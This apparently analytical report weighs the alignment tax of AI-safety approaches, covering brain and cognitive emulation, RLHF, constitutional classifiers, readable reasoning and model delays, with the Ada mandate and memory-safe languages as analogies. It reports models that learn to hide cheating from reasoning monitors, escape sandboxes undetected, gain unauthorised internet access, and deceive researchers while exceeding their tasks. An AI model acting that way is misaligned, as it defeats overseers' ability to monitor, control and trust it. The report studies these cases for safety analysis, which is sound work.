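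The argument also assumes that emulations arrive before AI can do most human work. Hanson thought this likely, partly because AI researchers he had asked judged that their fields had come only 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human ability in 20 years. Progress since then has been far faster. Mainstream AI is also easy to copy, and its copies need far less hardware than emulations would. Hanson's reasoning about copied workers is therefore now a better argument that AI agents will dominate than that emulations will.

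### Arriving after mainstream AI

Schons roughly forecasts that the first convincing mouse emulation will cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, and that the first human one will cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s. The forecast depends on success with a smaller animal first. The human emulation could easily cost ten times more and take 20 to 50 years longer. Even on the earlier date, emulation would be far from date-competitive, because the wait would be longer than the roughly 13 years without profits that even worried players would accept in Dalrymple's game.

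AI could speed up the research, but Schons doubts that it would shorten the whole process in proportion, because much of the work is handling tissue and waiting for chemical reactions. Researchers would also have to test their methods on mice before destroying a human brain. An AI system that could solve the remaining scientific problems could probably also do most of the jobs intended for emulations. Emulations would have time to catch up only if governments or developers halted progress on mainstream AI for years.

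Brain emulations would also compete with AI systems designed for the work. Evolution shaped the brain to control a body on very little energy, and much of what the brain does is irrelevant to legal research or programming. A faithful emulation would reproduce that irrelevant activity, along with human limits on memory and attention. An emulated mathematician, for example, would be no better than the original at writing the enormous proofs that AI agents now produce.

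Engineers might reduce the cost by training a smaller neural network to imitate an emulation. The gap between 10¹⁹ operations a second and Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ suggests large savings are possible. But the smaller network would be only a simulation, like the language model trained on a diary, and it might behave quite differently from the person in situations its training didn't cover. The reason for trusting the network more than mainstream AI would therefore weaken as its cost fell.

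Even a full emulation might not reproduce someone people trust. Schons expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains and to lack any individual's memories or personality. In that case, a buyer could not choose a person with a long record of good judgement. If researchers did copy such a person, that record would not show how they would behave as software, working alongside thousands of copies of themselves.

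That leaves work that specifically requires a human mind, perhaps even a particular one. A living person could do most paid work of this kind for $100 an hour, so the case for emulation is stronger for uses outside the market.

### Whether the research would help mainstream AI first

Some of the field's own goals support the concern that partial emulations would help ordinary AI developers first. Schons hopes brain models will let scientists study the computational solutions found in nature and use them elsewhere. Nexithon Technologies suggests AI developers could copy useful circuits from brain maps instead of training systems from scratch.

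Neuroscience's past influence on AI gives less cause for concern. Research on the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, but the transformers behind current language models owe little to neuroscience. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts average global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year. If that research accounted for 3 per cent of AI progress, an extra $100 million would bring advanced AI forward by about two days.

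This average could conceal a small chance of a breakthrough. If the same $100 million had a 1 per cent chance of producing a discovery that brought advanced AI forward by five years, the expected acceleration would be 18 days. Both percentages are guesses, but they suggest that the danger comes mainly from rare discoveries rather than from the steady flow of results. Mapping a brain's wiring seems less likely to lead to such a discovery than working out how the brain learns, but a useful emulation needs both.

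### Imitating human reasoning without copying a brain

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, has proposed a cheaper way to get some of the same benefits. In *Cognitive Emulation: A Naive AI Safety Proposal* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour describe AI systems that reason as people do, without simulating any neurons. Such a system would solve problems through steps a person could follow. Its designers would use opaque neural networks as little as possible and would know the limits of the system's abilities in advance. The aim is a system that is as safe as a human, for similar reasons.

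To review a contract, a mainstream model might read the whole document and return a verdict. A cognitive emulation might instead list the clauses, compare each with the relevant law, record its reasons and pass the record to a separate check before combining the results. A lawyer could then find the step where the emulation went wrong.

The extra steps add expense and time, but much less than emulating a brain would. Even if they made AI work ten times as expensive, an hour would cost $500, or one-eightieth of Schons' figure for an emulation. The system would run on ordinary chips and could use existing language models for individual steps, so it would not need a brain scan or a theory of synapses. This makes it far more competitive than whole brain emulation on both cost and how soon it could be ready.

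A system that reasons only in steps people can follow gives up whatever mainstream AI gains by reasoning in ways people can't follow, and that loss grows as AI surpasses human experts. The argument for its safety also has weaknesses, because the individual steps may still depend on neural networks that nobody fully understands, and a written record of reasons doesn't prove that those reasons produced the answer. A law firm might well pay ten times as much for a review it can check, since $500 is still little compared with the cost of a bad contract. A frontier developer competing to build the most capable AI would have much less reason to accept these limits.

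## What AI developers have paid for safety so far

Frontier developers have so far given up only small amounts of money, time and performance for safety. These amounts give a rough idea of the penalty developers might accept to adopt the results of a successful moonshot. The most widely adopted safety method even improved the product.

### Training on human feedback

After its initial training, a language model continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. If asked for the capital of France, it may produce more quiz questions. Developers correct this with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training pushes the model towards answers that this network scores highly.

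Researchers measure the alignment tax of this training by giving a model the same tests before and after it. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023), for example, used tests of common sense, reading comprehension and translation. The losses were small, at least for large models. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found that a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers didn't hurt the performance of large models. A year later, another Anthropic team found that training with human feedback made small models clearly worse at standard tests but improved the results of models with 13 or 52 billion parameters on many of them.

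OpenAI's results were similar. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that training GPT-3 on human feedback made it worse at some reading and translation tests, but that mixing in some of the original training text removed most of the loss. The extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-3 originally. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The paper called the method a low-tax technique and warned that developers might not adopt one with a high tax.

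Training on human feedback then spread through the industry without any law or agreement, because a developer that skipped it would have had a product few people could use. Its success is therefore almost no evidence of how much developers would give up for safety. Human feedback also gave developers a reason to improve only the behaviour that users notice and like. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter people, partly as a result of training on users' ratings.

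### A filter that became much cheaper

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a better test, since most customers gain nothing from them. These AI models read conversations and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 more refusals.

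Sharma and colleagues considered this practical. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same two drawbacks had limited the system's use. In the meantime, Anthropic had switched on classifiers of this kind for Claude Opus 4, its most capable model in May 2025, but not for the cheaper Sonnet 4, released the same day. Sonnet 4 was also less dangerous, so cost may not have been the only reason for leaving them off.

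The new system saves computing by reusing work that the main model has already done. A very simple classifier, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity as it writes, which costs almost nothing. It passes about 5.5 per cent of conversations to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. Cunningham and colleagues compared several designs, and paid people to attack them:

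| Design | Computing needed (older design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

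The 3.5 per cent is a share of the older classifiers' computing, not the main model's. If the older design still added about 24 per cent to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1 per cent. The improvement in refusals is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, but they measured only 0.073 per cent when they tested the older design themselves.

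Broader filters meet more resistance. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of its Mythos model that blocks high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic also restricted its use for developing frontier AI, without telling users when the restriction applied. Fortune (2026) reported that after researchers complained, Anthropic agreed to tell users whenever it passed a flagged request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Even with these restrictions, Fable 5 topped every major benchmark, so Anthropic did not have to offer an inferior product to make it safer.

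### Whether developers will keep reasoning readable

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a second model can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. Developers got this safeguard as a by-product, because reasoning in words produced better answers, but keeping it could require major trade-offs.

One reason is that words carry little information from one reasoning step to the next. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits back to the start of the network, while the internal state that produced it might contain 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 128,000 bits. A model that fed this state straight back into itself might reason more efficiently, but nobody could read its reasoning. Reasoning in ordinary words also costs more money. At $30 per million tokens, 20,000 tokens of reasoning cost 60 cents, while a private shorthand one-tenth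 as long would cost 6 cents.

Developers have said they want to keep models' reasoning readable. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers suggested that developers might have to accept a "monitorability tax" by not training models based on the content of their reasoning. They had found that a model punished for writing about cheating could learn to cheat without mentioning it. In July 2025, researchers from several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, urged developers to consider how their training choices affect monitoring, but this recommendation was not binding.

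Models' readable reasoning is becoming less informative. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight could deteriorate (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties monitors depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

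*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing any reasoning, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model could solve only problems that would take such a student six minutes. It also reports that recent models were better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

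AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which it refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with the safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. These results make written reasoning more valuable as a safeguard, but models are learning to complete tasks without writing their reasoning out.

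They don't show that any developer has given up readability to save money. A model that can solve harder problems without writing anything down may simply be a better model. But if an unreadable design became 20 per cent cheaper to run, a developer that rejected it would pay 25 per cent more than its rivals for the same work, a slightly larger increase than the 2025 classifiers caused. It would pay this extra amount for as long as its rivals used the cheaper design.

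### Delayed and withheld models

Developers have also accepted delays. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model with downloadable weights for more safety tests, and released it about three weeks late. The model was free, so OpenAI lost little revenue.

The delays in 2026 affected more valuable models. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (Reuters, 2026). About a month later, on 23 October, OpenAI announced in *Securing our frontier model training environment* that it was resuming training. Before resuming, it strengthened the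 isolation of its training systems and had its strongest models try to break out.

During that pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). In tests, the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

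On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its latest model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company is also limiting employees' use of the model and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safeguards by January. Anthropic had already delayed some launches because its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models.

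Neither company has said how much these delays cost. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company has often given up "revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", but gives no amounts. Suppose, for illustration, a developer earns $4 billion a month and a new model would raise that by 10 per cent. Since customers keep paying for the old model, a six-week delay costs about $550 million, or just over 1 per cent of a year's revenue. If a rival used those six weeks to take 5 per cent of the developer's business for a year, that would cost another $2.4 billion. The cost of a delay may therefore depend far more on what rivals do in the meantime than on the delay itself.

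The 2026 delays did less commercial damage than they might have. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, so it already had a new model to sell. Several companies' models had escaped from test environments that summer, and industry leaders were calling for a general slowdown, so each company had less reason to fear that the others would speed ahead. OpenAI might also have held GPT-6.1 Astra back for commercial reasons alone, because a model that lies and exceeds its permissions is a bad product.

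An earlier delay probably cost Anthropic much more. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it publicly until March 2023. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in between and became the leader in the consumer market. Anthropic might not have matched ChatGPT's success even if it had released Claude first, but this is the best example of how much a developer can lose by delaying a release for a few months while a rival goes ahead.

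### Promises that depended on rivals

Some developers have loosened their safety commitments or made them conditional on what competitors do. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it weaken its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

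Anthropic had promised to delay models that could pose catastrophic risks if its safeguards were inadequate, but it revised this promise in February 2026. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*, which cites Axios, the promise now applies only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The racing models would predict this, because a developer gains much less from restraint when a rival is close behind and may not show any.

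*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the thinking behind Anthropic's policy, argues that voluntary commitments don't have to be ironclad to be useful, because governments can more easily require practices that many developers already follow. Amodei adds that these commitments spread through recruitment, since other companies almost always become more interested in a safety practice when candidates tell them it was why they chose Anthropic. This seems likely to work best for practices that are easy to copy. A rival might publish a risk report to attract better engineers, but probably wouldn't replace its main product to do so.

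Developers have sometimes put off even safety measures that take little time. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Google released the model in March 2025 and published its safety report several weeks later, and one governance expert called the report "meager". *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, argues that the release broke promises Google had made to governments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Waiting for the report would have delayed the release by a few weeks at most.

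### Adding a safeguard or replacing the model

Developers might accept larger sacrifices for safety than they have so far. Anthropic, for example, might have accepted six months instead of six weeks if it had thought the danger great enough. But all these measures left the developer with the same kind of model, running on the same chips and maintained by the same staff. Most were also easy to reverse. A developer can switch off a classifier or end a pause within a day if a rival pulls ahead, but if it had rebuilt its products around a different architecture, returning to mainstream AI could take years.

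The penalties would also be much larger than any that a frontier developer has accepted for its main product. The most expensive safety measure with a published cost added about a quarter to the computing bill, and even that limited its use. An emulation would cost hundreds of times as much per hour as an AI agent, and certifiable image classifiers lose at least 10 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

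Developers' behaviour is more relevant to the gatekeepers of guaranteed safe AI, which can check a mainstream model's actions without replacing it. Like the classifiers' overhead, theirs might start high and fall with further engineering. But the classifiers' overhead fell because they used signals that the model already produced, while a gatekeeper needs a world model and a proof, which the AI system doesn't normally produce. Gatekeepers may also block far more. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse one request in 2,000, whereas the gatekeeper in the power-line example left 11 per cent of the line's capacity unused because of a modest error in its world model.

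## The US military's Ada mandate and buying power as a lever

Frontier developers have made only small sacrifices for safety on their own, but a large enough customer could demand bigger ones. The usual way to do this is a procurement mandate, which requires suppliers to use a given technology. From the 1980s until 1997, the US Department of Defense required its programmers and suppliers to use Ada, a programming language designed to catch mistakes that other languages let through. Ada became the most common language in American weapon systems, but it hardly spread beyond them.

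A mandate works because suppliers are afraid of losing the buyer. Suppose a supplier earns 40 per cent of its profit from one buyer, and switching all its products to a safer technology would cost it 10 per cent of its profit. It will switch, and its other customers will get the safer technology too. If the buyer accounts for only 1 per cent of its profit, the supplier will make more money by refusing. It could also seek an exemption or build a special version for that buyer, but then the wider market wouldn't change.

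### What Ada checks

Suppose a program controls eight fuel valves on an aircraft, numbered 1 to 8, and keeps a list of which are open. Because of a mistake in a calculation, it tries to close valve 9. If the program is written in C, which leaves such checks to the programmer, it will probably overwrite whatever comes after the list in memory, perhaps the altitude reading, and keep running. In Ada, the programmer can declare that valve numbers run from 1 to 8. The program then raises an error as soon as it calculates a 9, and the programmer can decide in advance how the program should respond.

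Ada catches other mistakes before the program runs. A C programmer who means to test whether the valve number equals 3 but types one equals sign instead of two will set the number to 3. An Ada compiler rejects the equivalent mistake.

These checks originally reduced performance. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review requested by the Pentagon, describes a 1985 study for the US aviation regulator that compared five languages. Ada had the highest total score but the lowest for efficiency, with 8.0 points out of 16.4, compared with 11.8 for C. In a 1991 follow-up, which used expert ratings but no speed tests, Ada scored 10.7, almost the same as the 10.9 for C++, C's successor.

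### From hundreds of languages to one

The Pentagon originally pursued Ada more to cut costs than to improve safety. In 1974 it expected to spend more than $3 billion a year on developing software, and its systems used over 300 languages or versions of languages, according to *Programming Language* (1989), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. The better-known figure of 450 comes from a paper by David Fisher, who advised the project that led to Ada. When Hook, Brykczynski and colleagues asked him about it for *A Survey of Computer Programming Languages* (1995), he didn't recall anyone making a systematic count. Each language needed its own tools and specialists, and sometimes only a system's original developer could maintain it.

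No existing language met the Pentagon's requirements, so the Pentagon held a competition to design a new one. A team led by Jean Ichbiah won in 1979. Its language, Ada, became a military standard in 1980 and an American national standard in 1983. In June 1983, a senior Pentagon official ordered the armed services to use Ada for new mission-critical systems starting in 1984.

The full mandate came in April 1987, when the Department of Defense's *Computer Programming Language Policy* (1987), or Directive 3405.1, made Ada the single language for weapons, intelligence, and command and control. Other software also had to use Ada unless another approved language would be cheaper over the system's lifetime. C was not on the approved list. Projects that wanted an exception needed a separate waiver for each system or subsystem, supported by analyses of cost and risk. But off-the-shelf commercial software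 needed no waiver if the Pentagon didn't modify or maintain it. The directive even put such products ahead of new Ada software if they were the better choice over the system's lifetime.

Congress then put the requirement into law. In 1990, Michael Feldman posted online a clause from that year's defence appropriations act. It required all Pentagon software to be written in Ada after 1 June 1991, "where cost-effective", unless a designated official granted an exemption. A few months after that date, GAO's *Programming Language* (1991) found that the services interpreted the waiver rules differently and that only the Army and the Air Force required Ada for information systems.

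The National Research Council advised the Pentagon to keep requiring Ada for warfighting software and drop the requirement elsewhere. It also advised spending about $15 million a year on Ada's tools and user community, or else ending the requirement entirely. On 29 April 1997, the assistant secretary of defense ended the requirement for all software. Paige (1997), in *Use of the Ada Programming Language*, told the services to choose languages on engineering grounds. They still had to consider Ada, but no longer needed a waiver to reject it. Brown (1997), in *Weight of 1997-04-29 Paige Memo*, confirmed that the change took effect as soon as Paige signed the memo.

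### Whether Ada was better or cheaper

The most detailed comparison of Ada and C comes from Verdix, which sold programming tools for Ada. Verdix began writing its main product in C in 1983, started using Ada in 1986, and by 1991 had roughly equal amounts of each. *Comparing Development Costs of C and Ada* (Zeigler, 1995) analysed the company's records of every change. The comparison is unusually fair in one respect, because 60 of the 62 programmers had worked in both languages, using mostly the same tools.

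| | C | Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code, without comments | 1.51 million | 1.27 million |
| Development cost per line | $10.52 | $6.62 |
| Bug fixes per new feature | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Bugs found by customers, per 1,000 lines | 0.676 | 0.096 |

Ada code cost 37 per cent less per line than C and had about a seventh as many customer-reported bugs. Lines aren't quite comparable between languages, but a new feature also cost 63 per cent more in C. Zeigler suggests that Ada made programmers describe their code more fully, which let the compiler find mistakes earlier and made the code easier for colleagues to understand.

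The study's main weakness is that Verdix didn't assign the languages at random. C dominated the oldest and largest parts of the product, where bugs are likely to accumulate, and nobody independently wrote the same part in both languages. The programmers replaced one C component with an Ada version, and customers found 10 bugs in it over four years, compared with 31 in the original. But different people wrote the replacement to a new design, and they may have learned from the original's problems. Among the ten most expensive parts in each language, C needed only about 1.6 times as many fixes per feature as Ada, compared with about twice as many overall. Verdix also had a commercial interest in the result. A critic in the online discussion *Re: Justifying Development tools* objected that Zeigler had corrected for one variable after another afterward instead of designing an experiment.

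The National Research Council considered the study suggestive but not definitive. It also cites private data on 190 software projects, which support the advantage in quality but not the one in cost:

| Military software | Cost per line, Ada | Cost per line, C | Defects per 1,000 lines, Ada | Defects per 1,000 lines, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne and space weapons | $150 | $175 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
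| Ground-based weapons | $80 | $65 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Command and control | $75 | $75 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Telecommunications | $60 | $50 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Information systems | $30 | $25 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

At NASA, programs written in Ada had fewer than half as many errors as programs written in Fortran, an older scientific language. The Ada teams also cut costs by reusing more code, and NASA's analysts at first credited the language for the savings. When the Fortran teams began reusing code in the same way, they saved about as much.

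Ada was therefore probably safer than C at a similar cost. Its equivalent of an alignment tax was small, and perhaps negative for some weapons. If a safer technology with so small a tax failed to spread, an alignment moonshot with a much larger tax can't rely on a mandate from a single buyer.

### How far it spread

Hook and colleagues surveyed large Pentagon programmes in 1994, near the end of the mandate. They counted 49.7 million lines of Ada in weapon systems and 32.5 million of C. Ada made up a third of the weapons code written in general-purpose languages, a category that also includes C and Fortran. In information systems, which handle tasks such as payroll and logistics, they counted 8.5 million lines of Ada and 22.7 million of Cobol, the main business language. The survey left out commercial software the Pentagon had bought, so it probably overstates Ada's share of everything the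 Pentagon used.

Ada was far less common elsewhere. The National Research Council cites estimates that it accounted for 2 per cent of all US computer applications, including military ones, and that fewer than 5 per cent of American programmers used it. In job advertisements from two newspapers in 1996, Ada made up less than 3 per cent of the references to programming languages and tools, while C and C++ each made up more than 23 per cent.

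### Why the market didn't follow

Few projects asked for a waiver from the Ada rule. The services had granted only 31 since 1992, even though they approved most requests. Many projects had ignored the rule instead. C was the Pentagon's second most common language for mission-critical software, though the Pentagon had never approved it. Other managers feared that asking for a waiver would reflect badly on them, and used Ada where it made no economic sense. Some gave up useful tools for designing screens and menus because the tools didn't produce Ada code.

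Enforcement was difficult because the Pentagon didn't know which projects used Ada. It gave GAO a list of 123 projects in October 1987, and another 76 had emerged by the following March. Stricter enforcement might have produced more Ada in defence software, but it would not have given a bank or a games company any reason to use it.

Poor compilers explain more of what happened outside defence. Ada was hard to compile, and for several years after 1980 the available compilers were slow, unreliable and expensive. Even Verdix, whose business was Ada, had to start in C because no good Ada compiler existed. Many organisations tried Ada in the mid-1980s, rejected it and invested in other languages. By the mid-1990s, Ada had become competitive on performance and cost, with compilers as good as its competitors' and one available for free, but most of those organisations were unwilling to reconsider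 it.

The shortage of programmers was partly a result of this early failure, and it made recovery harder. Of more than 2,300 institutions with computer science courses, only 285 taught any Ada, including just 6 of the 53 leading American departments in the survey. Students and engineers preferred languages that were in demand among employers, who in turn preferred those that graduates knew. The mandate may also have put some engineers off. The trade journalist John Keller quoted a marketing executive at Rational, which Verdix had become part of, who thought ending the requirement might reduce engineers' hostility to Ada.

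The most important reason was probably that the commercial market outgrew the Pentagon. The Pentagon was a dominant buyer of software when the project began, but only a large one by the 1990s, when companies were writing operating systems, databases and network software for millions of other customers. They designed these products to work with programs in C, and the software needed to connect them to Ada programs often came months or years later. As off-the-shelf products improved, the Pentagon bought more of them, so its exemption for such products covered a growing share of the software it used.

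The Pentagon had been more successful with Cobol. In the early 1960s it told manufacturers it wanted computers that could run Cobol, and they soon supplied compilers. The Pentagon was a much larger part of the computer market then than when it mandated Ada. Cobol also required a manufacturer to add only one compiler to its machines, whereas Ada required everybody who wrote software to change how they worked.

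### Where Ada and SPARK survive

Ada lasted in fields where mistakes have very serious consequences and much of the software is custom. Engineers have used it in airliners, railway signalling and medical instruments, as well as in weapons. Many of these users chose it without being ordered to by the Pentagon.

SPARK, a subset of Ada, goes further by letting engineers prove properties of a program before it runs. It leaves out or restricts Ada features that make proofs difficult. In the fuel-valve example, engineers could prove that the program never calculates a valve number outside 1 to 8. They could then remove the check from the finished program, which would run faster and be just as safe. British air traffic controllers use a SPARK program to predict conflicts between aircraft, and the chip maker Nvidia has used SPARK for some of its security software.

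The Pentagon's money created a lasting safe technology, but its mandate didn't change the wider market. A government could do something similar for a moonshot by paying for the first version and buying it for a few critical systems. This would make partial use more likely but would do little to bring about full replacement. Newer languages with strong safety checks, such as Rust, have had to win over commercial programmers without a mandate like Ada's.

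### Government as a customer for AI

Today's frontier developers depend far less on the Pentagon than its software suppliers did in the 1970s. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. OpenAI's contract ran for two years, so it was worth at most $100 million a year, or 1 per cent of the $10 billion in annualised revenue that OpenAI reported in June 2025. For a developer earning $4 billion a month, that amount would be about 0.2 per cent of revenue.

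These contracts don't include all government spending on AI, and some have since expanded. But even contracts ten times as large would be only 2 per cent of that developer's revenue. If profit were roughly proportional to revenue, a developer in that position would rather lose the government's business than adopt a safe design that cost it more than 2 per cent of its profit. It might still build a special version for the government.

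The US government has used its buying power mainly to get AI with fewer restrictions. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused the terms on 26 February because it wanted to keep its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. The following week, Hegseth declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days.

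The government also tried to put pressure on Anthropic's other business by telling federal agencies to cut ties with the company and military contractors not to deal with it even on unrelated work (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). In August, a judge ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but could not punish the company in this way. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case.

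A company has little to fear from losing a contract worth less than 1 per cent of its revenue, but losing every customer that also supplies the military would do it serious harm. A government that wanted safer AI could try to make the same threat, if the courts allowed it.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports, from documents obtained through a lawsuit, that the Pentagon also asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the phrase came from an early draft and that it rejected the wording. *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew this within hours. The Pentagon says that none of its current contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase.

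A military could want few refusals and still value safety. A commander may reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful orders a model will follow, but accept a specification the military wrote itself. Guaranteed safe AI might therefore suit a military better than a model with its developer's values built in. But a military that wants few refusals may not tolerate a gatekeeper that blocks some safe actions.

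Civilian and military purchasing rules include some safety-related requirements. A July 2025 executive order requires language models bought by federal agencies to answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and avoid "ideological dogmas such as DEI". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes an October 2026 memo that gives military buyers standard contract language for these principles and tells them to get enough information from suppliers to judge compliance. Truthfulness and admitting uncertainty would make AI safer, but these principles don't cover loss of control or catastrophic misuse. A future government could add requirements that do through the same paperwork.

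Suppliers already object to much milder demands than a moonshot would involve. The General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed an AI purchasing rule in June 2026 and received more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir called the rule's terms "fundamentally incompatible" with normal commercial practice and urged the agency to withdraw it. Nvidia warned that the rule would exclude models with downloadable weights, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and can't meet the rule's conditions. An industry coalition complained that contractors can't guarantee a model's neutrality or make developers disclose as much about the model's intermediate steps as the rule requires. Some companies said they might have to sell to the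 government through other agencies.

A mandate for safe AI would face a worse version of the Ada problem. In the 1980s the Pentagon still commissioned much of its software, so it could specify the language before anyone wrote the code. Developers build frontier models for the commercial market and then offer them to the government. An exemption for off-the-shelf products would cover nearly all frontier models, but a mandate without that exemption could leave the government with weaker AI than its contractors and rivals use. A rule binding every seller would avoid that disadvantage within one country, but it would require legislation rather than a purchasing decision.

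## The slow move to memory-safe programming languages

The commercial programmers whom the Ada mandate didn't cover kept writing operating systems, browsers and other system software in C and C++. Both languages leave the programmer responsible for using the computer's memory correctly, and memory mistakes have caused most of the serious security flaws in some of the world's most widely used software. Safer languages had existed for decades, but they began to replace C and C++ in Android, Google's phone operating system, only after Rust, a newer language, removed most of the performance penalty.

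### How a memory error lets an attacker in

Three lines of C are enough to create a serious flaw:

```
char name[8];
int is_admin = 0;
strcpy(name, input);
```

The first line sets aside eight bytes of memory for a user's name. The second records that the user isn't an administrator. The third copies whatever the user typed into the space for the name, without checking its length. If the user types 20 characters, the first eight fill the space and the rest overwrite whatever comes next in memory, which may be `is_admin`. C treats any nonzero number as true, so the user would then become an administrator.

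The attacker can often do worse by typing exactly the right bytes to replace the return address, which the computer stores close by. This address determines where the program continues after this piece of code, so replacing it lets the attacker choose which instructions run next. Modern systems have defences against this trick, but attackers have repeatedly found ways round them.

Another common mistake is to use memory after releasing it. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a case from its Edge browser. The browser stored the address of some of a web page's data, then ran more of the page's code, which could release that data. The browser kept using the old address, although the memory might now hold something else, possibly something an attacker had put there.

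Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (2019) reports that memory errors caused about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities the company fixed and catalogued each year. The proportion had hardly changed in more than a decade, despite training, code reviews and automated tools for finding mistakes. *Memory safety*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, analysed 912 serious security bugs found since 2015 and also attributed about 70 per cent to memory errors. Half of those errors came from programs using memory after releasing it.

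### Why safe languages did not replace C

Most languages prevent these errors by managing memory automatically. A garbage collector, a program that runs alongside the main one, finds data that is no longer used and frees its memory. Programmers don't free memory themselves, so they can't free it too early. The language also checks, while the program runs, that each access to a list stays within the list.

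Garbage collection takes time and memory. In 2005, Matthew Hertz and Emery Berger found that Java programs with a garbage collector needed about five times as much memory to run as fast as they would with manual management. With only twice as much, they ran about 70 per cent slower. That may be acceptable for a payroll system, but not for an operating system, which has to leave most of the machine's resources to other programs. Microsoft also lists among the advantages of C++ its predictable timing, speed, small size and ability to run almost anywhere without extra components.

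Companies had also accumulated too much C and C++ to replace. Google (2025) estimates that it has around a billion lines of C++ and some 10,000 developers. If each developer could rewrite and test 200 lines a day, replacing it all would take them about two years, during which they could work on nothing else. The rewritten programs would have no new features to sell, and rewriting them would introduce new bugs.

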